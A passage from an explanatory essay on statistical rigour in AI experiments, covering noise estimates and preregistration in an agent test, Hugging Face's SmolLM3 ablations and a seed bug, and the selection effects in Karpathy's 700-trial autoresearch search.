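To measure noise, Renor compared the system with itself. The agent attempted the same 48 tasks twice without reminders. Nothing had changed between the two rounds, but 9 tasks (19%) had a different outcome, and the number solved rose from 25 to 28. If d is the share of tasks that change outcome and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference between two rounds is about

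√(d/n) = √(0.1875/48) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 18 points. Detecting a 5-point effect would take nearly 600 tasks. A team that makes this comparison early can find out that its planned test is too small before spending its budget on it.

The next step is to freeze the design. Renor wrote down the rules in advance and stored a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. A timestamped log records the later decisions. It shows that Renor settled the final form of the main measure only five minutes before saving the first results, and that this form departed from the original plan, so readers can judge how much this matters.

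*Testing Settlement Flags after Late Evidence and Process Restart* (2026), a study of software that records purchases, separates pilot from test more cleanly. The researchers used 19 pilot cases to design a set of 504 cases. A separate AI-assisted review then approved the protocol, cases and programs before the formal runs began. Each of two methods was run once on every case, for a total of 1,008 formal runs.

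Renor's results show why a team should report every outcome. On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with reminders and 25 without, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. That gain was well within the noise, and Renor planned a second test on 50 new tasks, excluding any used for tuning and debugging. On these, the agent solved 18 with reminders and 23 without, a loss of 10 percentage points. Over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with reminders and 48 without. A team that stopped after the first 48 tasks could have reported that the reminders looked promising.

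A more striking pattern also disappeared. In the first 16 tasks, the agent's private reasoning leaked into its output in 6 runs with reminders and in none without. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if Renor had looked only at leaks. Renor wrote the hypothesis as code before looking at the reminder runs on the other 32 tasks. Those tasks had 5 leaks with reminders and 5 without. The paper labels 23 tests as unplanned. A few had p-values below 5%, but none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

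Failed and repeated runs need a record too. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks, and a team retries each failure once without reporting it, assuming something went wrong. If half the retries succeed, the agent will appear to solve 75%. *CARE* guards against this by giving each retry its own identity, so a failed attempt stays in the record. In *Testing Settlement Flags*, the main score comes from the first execution of each case, and the researchers chose in advance which ten cases to repeat. One pilot run in *CausalVerify* lacked detailed measurements, and the researchers marked them as permanently unknown instead of filling them in later.

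Renor also kept runs in which the memory aid had not worked as intended. This happened in 22 of the first 48 runs with reminders, often because there was no finding to show. Dropping those runs would have left the tasks on which the agent found something useful, which may have been easier.

### Small tests at Hugging Face

Model builders run far more searches than formal tests. Hugging Face ran over 100 ablations for SmolLM3, each changing one thing. If a change helped, it became part of the baseline for the next test.

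This is a sensible way to search, but the team can't add up the gains. If five adopted changes each appear to add 1 point and half of each gain is luck, the real total is 2.5 points, even if the changes don't interfere with each other. Hugging Face partly avoided this problem because it only required some changes to do no harm. One of these stopped the model from connecting unrelated documents in the same stretch of training text. It made no noticeable difference on short texts, and the team adopted it because it speeds up training on long ones. The team also trained a model with this and two other changes to check that they didn't interfere with each other.

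A test can use less compute without using a smaller model. For ablations after pretraining, Hugging Face almost never switches to another model, because behaviour depends too much on the model. It uses less data and simpler methods instead. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a guide to testing business agents, similarly uses 5–15% of the scenarios for quick tests but never a weaker model, because how well a model follows instructions is specific to that model.

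Several small-scale results did not carry over to larger models. At 1 billion parameters, the optimizer Muon beat AdamW when the team tuned it well, and AdEMAMix did about as well as Muon. At 3 billion parameters, training with Muon or AdEMAMix broke down more often, and the team chose AdamW. Hugging Face also reports that the Chinese company MiniMax tried a form of attention that needs less compute. It looked promising in smaller experiments, but larger models that used it were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. MiniMax left it out of its M2 model, also citing problems with numerical precision and immature software.

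Other surprises had nothing to do with model size. Within hours of launching the full SmolLM3 run, the team saw training speed drop sharply. One cause was a data-loading program that built an index covering every planned training step. The index was small in tests of 32,000 steps but enormous for a run of 3.2 million. The team later reproduced the slowdown on a single machine by entering the full number of steps. A small debugging run could have caught the bug, but only if the team had set it to the full number of steps.

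The most expensive bug was also present in the small tests. The 3-billion-parameter model did not fit on one chip, so the team split it across two, and the code mistakenly used the same random seed on both. As a result, the starting weights of the two halves were correlated. Nobody noticed the bug in the 3-billion-parameter ablations because their results made sense. Comparing two models with the same bug can easily give a normal-looking difference, since both are worse than they should be.

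The team found the problem only after 1 trillion tokens, when the new model was doing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same point. Engineers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, saw that the split made it worse, fixed the seeds and restarted the run. So a small experiment identified the bug, but only after a comparison with an older model had shown that there was one. The bug may also explain why Muon and AdEMAMix failed at 3 billion parameters, though Hugging Face has not confirmed this. Until someone repeats those runs with the corrected code, they are weak evidence that either optimizer fails at larger sizes.

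### Seven hundred trials and one larger run

Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" experiment of March 2026 is a good example of a search followed by a confirmation. An AI agent tried about 700 changes to nanochat, Karpathy's compact code for training small language models, and kept about 20. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tested changes on a 12-layer model and kept those that lowered the loss on held-out text. Karpathy then applied the kept changes to a 24-layer model.

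The outcome at 24 layers was "time to GPT-2", which nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines as the time eight H100 chips need to train a model that beats GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. This time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%.

The search alone would have been weak evidence. Suppose none of the 700 changes had any effect, and the agent kept everything that beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. About 16 changes would pass by chance, close to the 20 the agent actually kept. The agent may have used a stricter rule, and its runs may have been very consistent, but we can't tell either from a list of 20 winners.

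The 24-layer run is better evidence because it wasn't one of the 700 trials. It also measured training time instead of loss, so the changes cannot merely have exploited quirks of the loss measurement. The 11% gain makes it unlikely that all 20 changes were lucky accidents, although Karpathy would need to repeat both the old and new recipes to know how much the time varies by chance.

gu-log goes further and reports that the improvements were additive and transferred to the larger model. But Karpathy tested all the changes together, so a few may even slow the larger model's training down while others make up for it. Prime Intellect, a company that had AI agents compete to train a model in as few steps as possible, found such a case. When it removed components from its agents' best recipe one at a time and retuned some settings, it saved about 20 more steps because some of the components had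 been doing harm.

The same check would be practical for nanochat. Training the 24-layer model 20 times, leaving out a different change each time, would take about 290 chip-hours, roughly as much as one of Hugging Face's standard 1-billion-parameter test runs. But the results might be hard to interpret, because the changes saved 13 minutes in total, an average of 40 seconds each, and a 40-second difference could easily be less than the variation between runs. Removing the changes in groups of five would give clearer results.

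One run at twice the depth also cannot show a trend. The gain might be 11% at every size, or it might have been 20% at 12 layers and be shrinking toward zero. The 12-layer search measured loss, not time to GPT-2, so the two results can't be plotted on one curve. nanochat's documentation requires leaderboard entries to work across model depths, which is a useful safeguard. Testing the old and new recipes at a third depth, with several seeds, would show whether the advantage was shrinking.

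The evidence supports the claim that about 20 changes, chosen on a 12-layer model, together cut the time to GPT-2 by 11% in one comparison at 24 layers. Saying that the agent discovered 20 improvements to language-model training would overstate it.

Karpathy expects large AI companies to work this way on a much bigger scale. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that he imagines swarms of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger and larger ones. Each promotion would be a new selection. If 20 ideas reach a middle size and the best five move up, those five ideas' scores at that size are again too high on average, and the company needs fresh runs to estimate the real gains. At the final size, it may have only one run, which includes all the surviving ideas, and no run without them for comparison.
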